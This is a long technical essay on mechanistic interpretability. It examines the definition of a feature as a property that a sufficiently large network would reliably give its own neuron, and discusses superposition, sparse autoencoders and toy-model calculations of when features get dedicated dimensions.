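# Defining a feature as what a large enough network would give its own neuron

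## Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers in the field use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image, a dog's snout, Arabic script, or a mention of a particular famous person. They have not agreed on what makes a property a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, uses a working definition in which a property is, roughly, a feature if a large enough network would give it a neuron of its own. The definition refers to a larger network, which may not exist, because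 of how neurons behave in existing networks.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron is the basic computing unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, which together form the layer's activation vector. This vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

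A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as neuron 3 up, neuron 40 up half as much, and neuron 200 down. Each neuron's own axis is one of infinitely many directions. Researchers have often found that directions carry meaning even where single axes do not. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

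If feature 1 has strength x₁ and direction w₁, feature 2 has strength x₂ and direction w₂, and so on, the activation vector h is then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Elhage and colleagues call a representation of this form linear, meaning that the activation vector is a linear function of the feature strengths. The feature strengths can still be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether an image contains a dog's snout is a very nonlinear function of its pixels.

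Whether the neuron axes matter depends on the architecture. They matter in some parts of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, but not in others. They matter in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers because these apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons receive the values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes. A set of axes that the architecture makes special in this way is called a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

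In the residual stream, by contrast, the architecture doesn't single out any particular coordinate, apart from a slight dependence in the normalization step. The stream is a running vector, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Because layers read and write through matrices of weights, one can multiply the stream by any invertible matrix, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network that computes the same function with entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, and asking what a neuron responds to makes sense only in such a basis.

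Trained transformers do not follow this argument exactly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the stream's coordinates lost their heavy tails but performance stayed the same, so the models did not need the special axes to perform well. They tentatively attributed these axes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation with a comparison of GPT-2 models. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a bell curve, was 140 under Adam and about 3 under plain gradient descent, although plain gradient descent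 also produced the worst language model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture make the activations much smaller even with Adam, so Adam may not be the only cause. "No privileged basis" therefore describes the architecture, and training can still favour some axes.

### Polysemantic neurons

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron in a privileged basis responded to one property. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves and little else, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models.

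*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, roughly the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Its activation alone does not show which property is present, so a neuron-by-neuron explanation of the network fails when it tries to say what such a neuron detects.

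### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer with 512 neurons represents 5,000 features, they can't each have their own neuron, and most neurons will help represent many features. One reason to expect more features than neurons is that large language models contain some information about little-known people, and Elhage and colleagues point out that there are presumably more such people than neurons.

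Superposition is possible because of two facts, one about geometry and one about the data. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more if the angles can deviate slightly from 90 degrees, and for any fixed tolerance the number grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04.

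Small overlaps still add up. Suppose that a later layer reads feature i by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. What it gets is

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ)

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. With random directions in 512 dimensions and five other features active at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.1, which does little harm to a signal of 1. With 500 others active, it is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that features are rarely active. This is plausibly true of most features, since few passages of text concern any given person and few patches of an image contain a dog's head.

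Near-orthogonality alone does not guarantee that a feature can be read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, illustrates this with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projection gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, and the reading is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, however, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

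How much error such collisions cause depends on how often features coincide. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two on-off features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is on. This reading fails only when both are on. If each is on independently with probability p = 0.01, that happens on one input in 10,000. Giving the dimension to the first feature alone, and always reading the second as off, would produce an error on one input in 100. The lower error rate requires a nonlinear readout, since the best linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

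Training does find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. The features differed in importance, meaning how heavily errors in each counted in the loss. When all the features were constantly active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by +0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove positive interference. A negative bias can, but it also lowers the active feature's output, from 1 to 0.69 if all directions have length 1.

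These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. The case for superposition in language models is less direct. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of it, since neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

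The loss function can also make neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and it determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Consistent with this, when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

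### Reading directions with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. The tool that Bricken and colleagues used is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a few active entries of a long list of directions. The list is its dictionary, the number of directions in it is the dictionary's width, and each entry is a latent, a candidate for a feature. The encoder computes how active latent i is on an activation vector h:

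fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here the weights eᵢ and the biases b and cᵢ are all learned. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions d₁ to dₙ:

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + fₙ(h)dₙ

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Without it, there would be no basis for choosing among the infinitely many combinations of, say, 4,096 directions that add up to the same 512-dimensional vector.

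One latent from a dictionary of that width responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so someone examining the 512 neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

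An SAE does not determine how many features there are, because the researcher chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer. A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a network is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

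### Three candidate definitions

A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had asked what the units of a network's representations are, if not neurons. Even the claim that a network has more features than dimensions requires some way of counting features. They considered three working definitions of a feature.

The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Earlier work on image classifiers had used the word this way, but the definition leaves out what made the observed examples interesting. Features such as curve detectors look like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones form in network after network. They also seem to be identifiable. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of them, and a definition that admits every function does not distinguish the two cases. It would count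 the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 as the detector of a single feature, so by definition no neuron would be polysemantic.

Another possible definition restricts features to properties that people can understand, like all the examples that prompted the search for a definition. Elhage and colleagues rejected this restriction because a network may detect something that nobody yet understands. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, relied on an important chemical structure unknown to chemists, that structure should still count as a feature.

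The remaining candidate defines features as the properties that get their own neurons in sufficiently large models. It is meant to exclude arbitrary mixtures without referring to human understanding. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind, but warned against becoming attached to any definition too early.

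## What the definition says

Elhage and colleagues define features as properties of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curves count as a feature, for example, because curve-detecting neurons seem to appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. Other properties have so far been found only in polysemantic neurons, but they hope that a large enough model would give each of these its own neuron. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and add in footnote 3 that it is "trickier than it seems".

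### A size for each feature

In a note, Elhage and colleagues count a property as a feature if "there exists a large enough model size such that it gets a ...", which they liken to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus. As they understand it, arbitrarily large models can still have a large fraction of their features in superposition. This seems to conflict with their other claim, that any given feature should eventually get a dedicated neuron as models grow, provided that some features are more important than others.

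The claim that every feature gets its own neuron in some large enough network is much weaker than the claim that one network is large enough for every feature. The required size may differ from feature to feature. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number. Elhage and colleagues often imagine an infinite list of features whose importance falls towards zero. A finite network can't give them all their own neurons, but each may still get one at some size.

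Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, describe a mathematical model that behaves this way. The number of features that a network of N neurons isolates in single neurons grows in proportion to N^(1/β), where β is greater than 1 and measures how steeply feature importance falls with rank. If β is 2 and the constant of proportionality is 1, a network with 10,000 neurons isolates the 100 most important features, and a network with a million isolates the top 1,000. The 500th feature gets its own neuron when the network reaches 250,000 neurons. Between 10,000 and a million neurons, the share of dedicated neurons falls from 1% to 0.1%. Since the model assumes more features than neurons at every size, nearly all features stay in superposition.

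Elhage and colleagues concede at the end of the note that the definition is often of little use. It helps with curve detectors, because researchers find them in a range of models above some minimal size. It is unhelpful for what they call the "much more common case" of features that people only hypothesize about or observe in superposition. This is a large concession, since polysemantic neurons were the reason for wanting a definition not limited to the neurons of existing networks.

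### The definition as a formula

An exact definition has to specify what stays fixed as the network grows. We call this the training setup, which consists of the data, the loss, the family of architectures and the optimizer. Two networks with the same setup and width differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Let Pₙ(f) be the probability, over seeds, that a trained network of width n has at least one neuron dedicated to property f. Let δ be the failure rate that we are willing to accept, say 5%. Then f is a feature if

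there is a width N such that Pₙ(f) ≥ 1 − δ for every n ≥ N.

This is the strong reading of the definition. The weak reading asks only that

there is a width n such that Pₙ(f) ≥ 1 − δ.

Neither condition specifies which neuron the feature must have. It may be neuron 40 in one network and neuron 307 in another, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

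The comparison with calculus fits the strong reading better. A sequence has the limit L if, for every tolerance ε above zero, all its terms beyond some point lie within ε of L. If we require the strong condition for every δ above zero, not just for 5%, it means that Pₙ(f) tends to 1 as n grows. The weak condition, extended in the same way, only requires Pₙ(f) to come as close to 1 as we like at some width or other, and it can be zero at the rest.

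Elhage and colleagues do not distinguish the two readings, and their wording gives some support to each. Taken literally, the restatement in note 3 is the weak reading, since it requires only one size. But "large enough" normally implies that anything larger would also do. Curve detectors qualify because people find them in "a range of models larger than some minimal size", which is close to the strong condition with N as the minimal size. "Reliably" would also be an odd word for a neuron that appears at one width and disappears at the next. They probably had something closer to the strong reading in mind.

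The two readings agree as long as a property that has gained a dedicated neuron never loses it in larger networks. This holds in the model of Dravid and colleagues, where features that already have their own neurons only become cleaner as the network grows. However, that model starts from a fixed list of features and determines which of them get neurons. It cannot represent a broad property being replaced by narrower ones, which is the case where the readings disagree.

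### Dedicated, reliably, sufficiently large

Most of the difficulty in the formula is in the word "dedicated". A dedicated neuron has to be selective, meaning that f is usually present when the neuron is active, and sensitive, meaning that the neuron is usually active when f is present. Either requirement alone is too easy to meet. A neuron that responds only to poodles is perfectly selective for dogs, and a neuron that is active on every input is perfectly sensitive to them. Both requirements need thresholds, which Elhage and colleagues do not give.

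High selectivity is hard to achieve for rare properties. Arabic script, for example, was present on 0.13% of tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used. A neuron that fired on all of those tokens and on only 1% of the others would have a selectivity of about 12%. Selectivity also depends on what counts as active. If we required a selectivity of 90%, a neuron that behaved like their Arabic latent would fail if we counted all its activations and pass if we counted only the strong ones.

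Dravid and colleagues use a different criterion in their model. They give each feature an isolation score, which compares how much of the variance in its most closely aligned neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from all the others. They call a feature detectable only if its score exceeds a threshold, which they set above 1. A detectable feature therefore accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so no neuron can be dedicated to two features. The criterion is lenient if the threshold is only just above 1, because a neuron with 51% of its variance from curves and 49% from everything else would pass, though few people would call it a curve detector.

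"Reliably" most naturally means across seeds, and this part of the definition excludes accidental mixtures. In the earlier model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, the loss is lowest when the neuron fires on two of the four. All six possible pairs are equally good, so each should appear in about one run in six. "A or B" is therefore not a feature of that task, even though some of the networks have a neuron for it. If the four features differed in frequency, though, one split could be best for every seed, and reliability would no longer exclude the mixture.

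A stricter standard would also vary the architecture and the data. The curve-detector example suggests this, because it refers to vision models in general and not to repeated runs of one model. Dravid and colleagues apply such a standard in their search for what they call Rosetta Neurons. They run two independently trained models from different families on the same inputs, correlate the activations of every neuron across the two models, and keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's closest match. This tests whether a neuron recurs but not whether it is dedicated to one feature, because two polysemantic neurons that responded to the same mixture would also match.

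In the formula, "sufficiently large" refers to width, which is a simplification. A transformer also has depth and a residual stream with its own width, and a property that takes several steps to compute may need more layers before extra neurons help. Elhage and colleagues write of "sufficiently sophisticated" vision models, and sophistication is not the same as width. Data matter too, since a network can't learn to detect a language that is missing from its training text. If the data stay fixed while width grows without limit, the neurons will eventually outnumber the training examples, and some may end up dedicated to single examples. If the data grow along with the network, the limit could look quite different. The formula's family of architectures therefore needs a rule for how depth and data change as width increases.

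Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, object that we do not know when a network is sufficiently large. Someone who fails to find a neuron for f therefore can't tell whether f is not a feature or the network is too small. The definition could still be meaningful, since a limit can exist even if nobody knows how large the network has to be.

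Göring and colleagues instead use feature dimensionality, which one can calculate for a given network. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line each have a dimensionality of 1/2, and five features arranged in a pentagon each have 2/5. A feature with a dimensionality of 1 has a direction at right angles to all the others, but it may still not have its own neuron, because that direction need not be the axis of a neuron. Calculating the measure also requires a list of features, and Göring and colleagues point out that one generally does not know which input features are relevant.

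### A neuron that gives way to two

An invented example shows how much the choice of reading matters. Written Norwegian has two standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Suppose a training corpus contains some Norwegian, 70% of it in Bokmål, and we train many networks at each of several widths. We call a neuron dedicated if its selectivity and sensitivity are both at least 90%, and we accept a failure rate of 5%. The table gives the share of seeds that produce each kind of dedicated neuron.

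| Width | Norwegian | Bokmål | Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 98% | 96% |
| 100,000 and above | under 1% | over 99% | over 99% |

Norwegian passes the weak reading, because 97% of the networks of width 1,000 have a neuron for it. It fails the strong reading, because whatever N we choose, there are wider networks that hardly ever have one. The bottom row matters here, since Norwegian would pass with N = 100,000 if its neuron had returned at that width and remained at all larger ones, despite being absent at 10,000. Bokmål and Nynorsk pass both readings. The weak reading therefore gives three features, one of which is the other two combined, and the strong reading gives only Bokmål and Nynorsk.

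The result also depends on the thresholds. Suppose the Bokmål neuron is active on 95% of Bokmål tokens and no Nynorsk tokens. It is then active on 66.5% of all Norwegian tokens, which is below our sensitivity threshold of 90%. If we had set that threshold at 60%, the neuron would count as dedicated to Norwegian, and Norwegian would pass the strong reading even though the neuron never responds to Nynorsk.

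The wider networks can still recognize Norwegian. A later layer can add the activations of the two neurons, and the sum is high whenever the text is in either standard. Anyone who wants to know what a network of width 10,000 represents would presumably want Norwegian included, but the strong reading excludes it.

### The task and the network

The definition concerns a training task, not a particular network. Pₙ(f) depends on the property, the width and the training setup, but not on the specific network a researcher is trying to understand. "Networks trained on this task would give f a neuron" and "this network represents f" can therefore each be true without the other.

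A network can lack some of the task's features. The toy model with two dimensions dropped three of its five features when all were constantly active. A network with five dimensions would have had room for all five at right angles, so all five may well be features of the task. A network can also represent something that may not be a feature of the task. For example, a network might have a neuron for "A or C" because of its random seed, although other networks trained on the same task usually don't represent that mixture.

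A hypothesis connects the two claims in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper suggests that the networks we observe are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", which represent exactly the same features without interference. If that is right, a small network represents whatever has a neuron in the larger network it simulates. However, this larger network is imaginary. We would construct it by taking the small network apart and giving each of its features a neuron. A larger network trained on the same data may learn features that the small one lacks, and it may divide up others, as in the Norwegian example. The definition refers to trained networks, so even if the simulation hypothesis were true, their dedicated neurons need not match what the small network represents.

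Many researchers avoid the problem by defining features within a single network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes.

The paper is about how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, and it ties each feature to one layer of one network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activation space of one component of a model. It adds the causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in ways associated with the concept. It also limits features to concepts that people can interpret, a restriction that Elhage and colleagues rejected.

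Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature in a network. At the lowest level, a decoder predicts the feature's value from the activations better than a predictor that doesn't use them. At intermediate levels, a researcher recovers the feature's direction or shows that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Finding a dedicated neuron in a larger network establishes none of these claims about a smaller one. A researcher can combine the two approaches by requiring that f be a feature of the task and that the network encode it at a stated level, but each requirement needs its own evidence.

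Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that people use it for both the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, and its content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the dedicated-neuron definition, the feature is the content and the neuron is its vehicle, but if a feature is defined as a geometric structure in activation space, the feature is a vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

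### Later restatements

Later writers often change the condition when they repeat the definition. The LessWrong forum post *in the context of ai interp what is a feature exactly* describes a feature as something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This version omits "reliably", so a neuron that appears under a single random seed might satisfy the condition.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, offer a version in which features are what a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had unlimited neurons. "Ideally" shifts the question from what training produces to what would be best for the network, and training may not find the best arrangement. They present this version only as an alternative to their main definition, in which features are the fundamental units of a network's representations and can't be broken down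 into simpler independent factors. By one test they discuss, a feature is reducible if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. Applied literally, this test would exclude Norwegian without referring to a larger network, but it would also exclude most other categories that have subtypes.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe the definition as covering whatever "an infinitely large neural net might devote a single neuron to". "Might" is much weaker than "will reliably", and an infinite network is not the same as every sufficiently large finite one. With no limit on neurons, an infinite network could keep a neuron for Norwegian alongside those for Bokmål and Nynorsk.

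Wattenberg and Viégas find it more helpful to think of a feature as "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". On this view, a feature can describe the input, such as "apple", an intermediate step of processing, or the output, such as "open mouth". Every activation in a deterministic network is a function of its input, so even "open mouth" is formally a property of the input. But Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that some features are hard to interpret because people look for their meaning in the input. Their criterion also gives a different answer in the Norwegian example. Norwegian could still be a feature at a width of 10,000, as long as later layers need the information that a text is Norwegian but not which standard it uses.

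## When theory predicts a dedicated neuron

In note 3 of their paper, Elhage and colleagues claim that any given feature should eventually get a dedicated neuron, "assuming the feature importance curve isn't flat". The curve shows how important each feature is, in order from most to least important. If the claim is false, some properties that networks represent will never count as features, however large the networks become. Elhage and colleagues do not prove the claim, but their toy model is simple enough that we can check by hand whether a feature eventually gets its own dimension, which is a first step towards getting its own neuron. In that model, the curve can slope downwards and still leave every feature sharing dimensions with others.

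### The toy model

The model compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover them. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, independently of the other features. A matrix W turns the input into a hidden vector h = Wx with m entries, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

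x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training chooses W and the biases b to minimize the average of

L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The input x represents the activation vector of an imagined larger network in which every feature already has its own neuron, h is what the small network stores, and x′ is its noisy copy of x. This makes the simulation hypothesis precise. But the model, like that of Dravid and colleagues, takes the list of features as given, so we can't use it to determine which properties belong on the list.

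As in the earlier two-feature example, storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, because the ReLU removes negative overlap. A linear model has no ReLU to remove this overlap and never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), keep only the second, with W = (0, 1), or store both with opposite signs, with W = (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each arrangement for different values of p and of the second feature's importance. They also trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. In both the calculation and the experiment, the second feature goes unlearned, shares the dimension or takes it over, depending on the setting. They call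 these switches phase changes because the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

These three arrangements only approximate the best one. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. The best weights can differ from 0, 1 and −1, and some of the transitions are smooth. He also found another arrangement, which occurs when both features are important and often active. In it, both features point the same way with weights of about 0.7.

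### A worked example

We can extend the same reasoning to many features with a simplified calculation, which we made for this text and did not take from the literature. It assumes an endless list of independent features in order of importance, all active with the same probability p. It also assumes that each dimension holds either one feature or two with opposite signs, and that all represented features have directions of length 1 and zero bias.

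A feature with its own dimension costs nothing, because the network recovers it exactly. For a feature that is left out, the best the network can do is always output its average strength, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the feature, so leaving out feature j costs

Iⱼ(p/3 − p²/4).

If features i and j share a dimension, then h = xᵢ − xⱼ. The network recovers both exactly unless both are active. When both are active, the output for the stronger one is too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6. Sharing costs feature i

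Iᵢp²/6

and costs feature j the same with Iⱼ in place of Iᵢ. At p = 0.01, leaving a feature out costs about 200 times as much as having it share.

Now suppose that feature i has its own dimension and that j is the most important feature left out. Letting j in saves Iⱼ(p/3 − p²/4) and costs (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)p²/6. Feature i should therefore keep its dimension to itself if

Iⱼ/Iᵢ < 2p/(4 − 5p).

At p = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 0.005, so feature i has to be about 200 times as important as the most important feature without a place. The right-hand side reaches 1 at p = 4/7. Above that value, even equally important features should not share a neuron.

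If features 1 to i have their own dimensions and the other m − i dimensions hold two features each, the network represents 2m − i features, so feature j, the most important one left out, has rank 2m + 1 − i. The table shows how many features get their own dimension at p = 0.01.

| Importance of feature i | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
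| 1/i | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/i² | 13 | 132 | 1,328 |
| 0.9ⁱ | 75 | 975 | 9,975 |

We can check the entry for 1/i and 100 dimensions directly. Giving feature 1 its own dimension reduces the loss by p²/6, or 1.667 × 10⁻⁵. It also pushes out feature 200, which increases the loss by (1/200)(p/3 − p²/4 − p²/6), or 1.646 × 10⁻⁵, so the loss is slightly lower overall. Giving feature 2 its own dimension as well would bring only half the reduction and push out feature 199, which is slightly more important than feature 200, so the loss would rise.

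The number of dimensions that hold a single feature depends heavily on the shape of the importance curve. If importance falls as 1/i, about 1% of the dimensions do so at every width, whereas if it falls as 0.9ⁱ, all but the last 25 do. However, the 1,000th feature on the 0.9ⁱ curve has an importance of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small to affect any real training run.

Trained networks behave in a broadly similar way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, where feature i had importance 0.7ⁱ. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, in opposite pairs, and the most important ones did so last. The calculation gives the same order. Three features have their own dimensions at p = 0.3, one does at p = 0.1 and none do at p = 0.01.

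The exact numbers are less reliable. When features are very sparse, trained networks pack them more tightly than in pairs, for example five features in two dimensions, and adjust their biases and the lengths of the features' directions to suit. The numbers also depend on the distribution of feature strengths. If features were either on or off, as in the two-feature example of Shi and colleagues, the threshold at p = 0.01 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.005, and the share for the 1/i curve would double to 2%.

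### When every feature gets a turn

On the 1/i curve, feature 1 gets its own dimension when the network reaches 99 dimensions, feature 10 at 993 and feature 500 at 49,625. Every feature on the list gets its own dimension at some width and keeps it at all larger widths, because the most important feature left out becomes less important as the network grows. The weak and strong readings therefore agree here, at least for dimensions. But at every width, about 99% of the dimensions hold two features and infinitely many features are not represented, so no width is large enough to give every feature its own dimension.

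This supports note 3, but only if importance falls far enough. At p = 0.01, a feature gets its own dimension only once the most important feature left out is less than about 0.5% as important. Suppose that the importance of feature i is 1 + 1/i, which falls from 2 towards 1. The most important feature left out is then always at least half as important as the top one, so no feature ever gets its own dimension. A curve that falls to zero, which Elhage and colleagues say they often have in mind, guarantees that every feature eventually meets the condition. The endless list matters too, because with a finite list, even equally important features all get their own dimensions once there are as many dimensions as features.

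Importance also has to be kept apart from frequency. If features are active with different small probabilities, the condition for feature i to keep its dimension becomes approximately

Iⱼ/Iᵢ < pᵢ/2.

The newcomer's own probability pⱼ cancels, because representing a rarer newcomer brings less benefit but also causes less interference, in the same proportion. If all features matter equally when present and differ only in rarity, the ratio on the left is therefore always 1, and no feature gets its own dimension, however rare its competitors are. This could be a serious problem for the claim in language models, where features may well differ more in how often they occur than in how much an error matters when they do.

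The prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. If two features never occur together, storing them with opposite signs adds no error. As long as any useful feature is left out, separating them has no benefit, even if both are extremely important. Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks put such features in opposite directions.

They also found that networks tend to put features that often occur together at right angles. When a network has room for only one of two such features, it represents a combination of the two, (a + b)/√2. That dimension is dedicated to something that is not on the list of features, which counts against the idea that a small network represents exactly the same features as the larger network it simulates. More recent theory suggests that correlations matter even more. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues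 (2026) in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another instead of interfering. The toy networks in that work arrange such features in clusters and cycles when dimensions are scarce or when training penalizes large weights.

### Capacity as a budget

The worked example allows a feature to have all of a dimension, half of one or none. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the share as a continuous quantity. They define the capacity of feature i as

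Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / (the sum, over every feature j including i, of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²)

This is another way of writing the feature dimensionality that Göring and colleagues calculate. The network divides a total capacity of at most m among its features.

The best division follows the economic rule of equal marginal returns. The network should give each feature more capacity until the last small increase lowers the loss by the same amount, λ, for all of them. If that increase still lowers the loss by more than λ when a feature reaches a capacity of 1, the feature gets a whole dimension. If even the first increase lowers the loss by less than λ, the network ignores the feature. Features share dimensions only between these two cases, and only if capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. The rule requires only that extra capacity never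 raises the loss and that the network can realize any division of the budget.

To get exact thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues analyse a network that has to compute v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … with too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The answer depends on their kurtosis k, which is 3 for a bell curve. If k is at most 3, the m features with the largest coefficients v get whole dimensions and the rest get nothing. If k is above 3, feature i gets

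- a whole dimension if vᵢ > λ,
- part of one if vᵢ is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ,
- nothing if vᵢ is lower still.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. For features that are usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero, the kurtosis k is 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. The pair calculation put the boundary at 4/7, or about 0.57. As dimensions are added, λ falls, and if the features' coefficients fall towards zero, λ eventually drops below the coefficient of any given feature. The budget account therefore supports note 3 under the same condition as before. Leaving out feature i increases the loss by an amount proportional to vᵢ². If that increase falls as 1/i, the number of features with a whole dimension is about 2/(k − 1) times the number of dimensions. At p = 0.01 this is 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for opposite pairs.

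The two models give sharply different results in other cases. With six features in three dimensions, five of them equally important, the squaring model at p = 0.01 gives the sixth a whole dimension once its coefficient is about 2.5 times that of the others. At that point, leaving it out adds about six times as much loss as leaving out one of the others. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues on six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share dimensions when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

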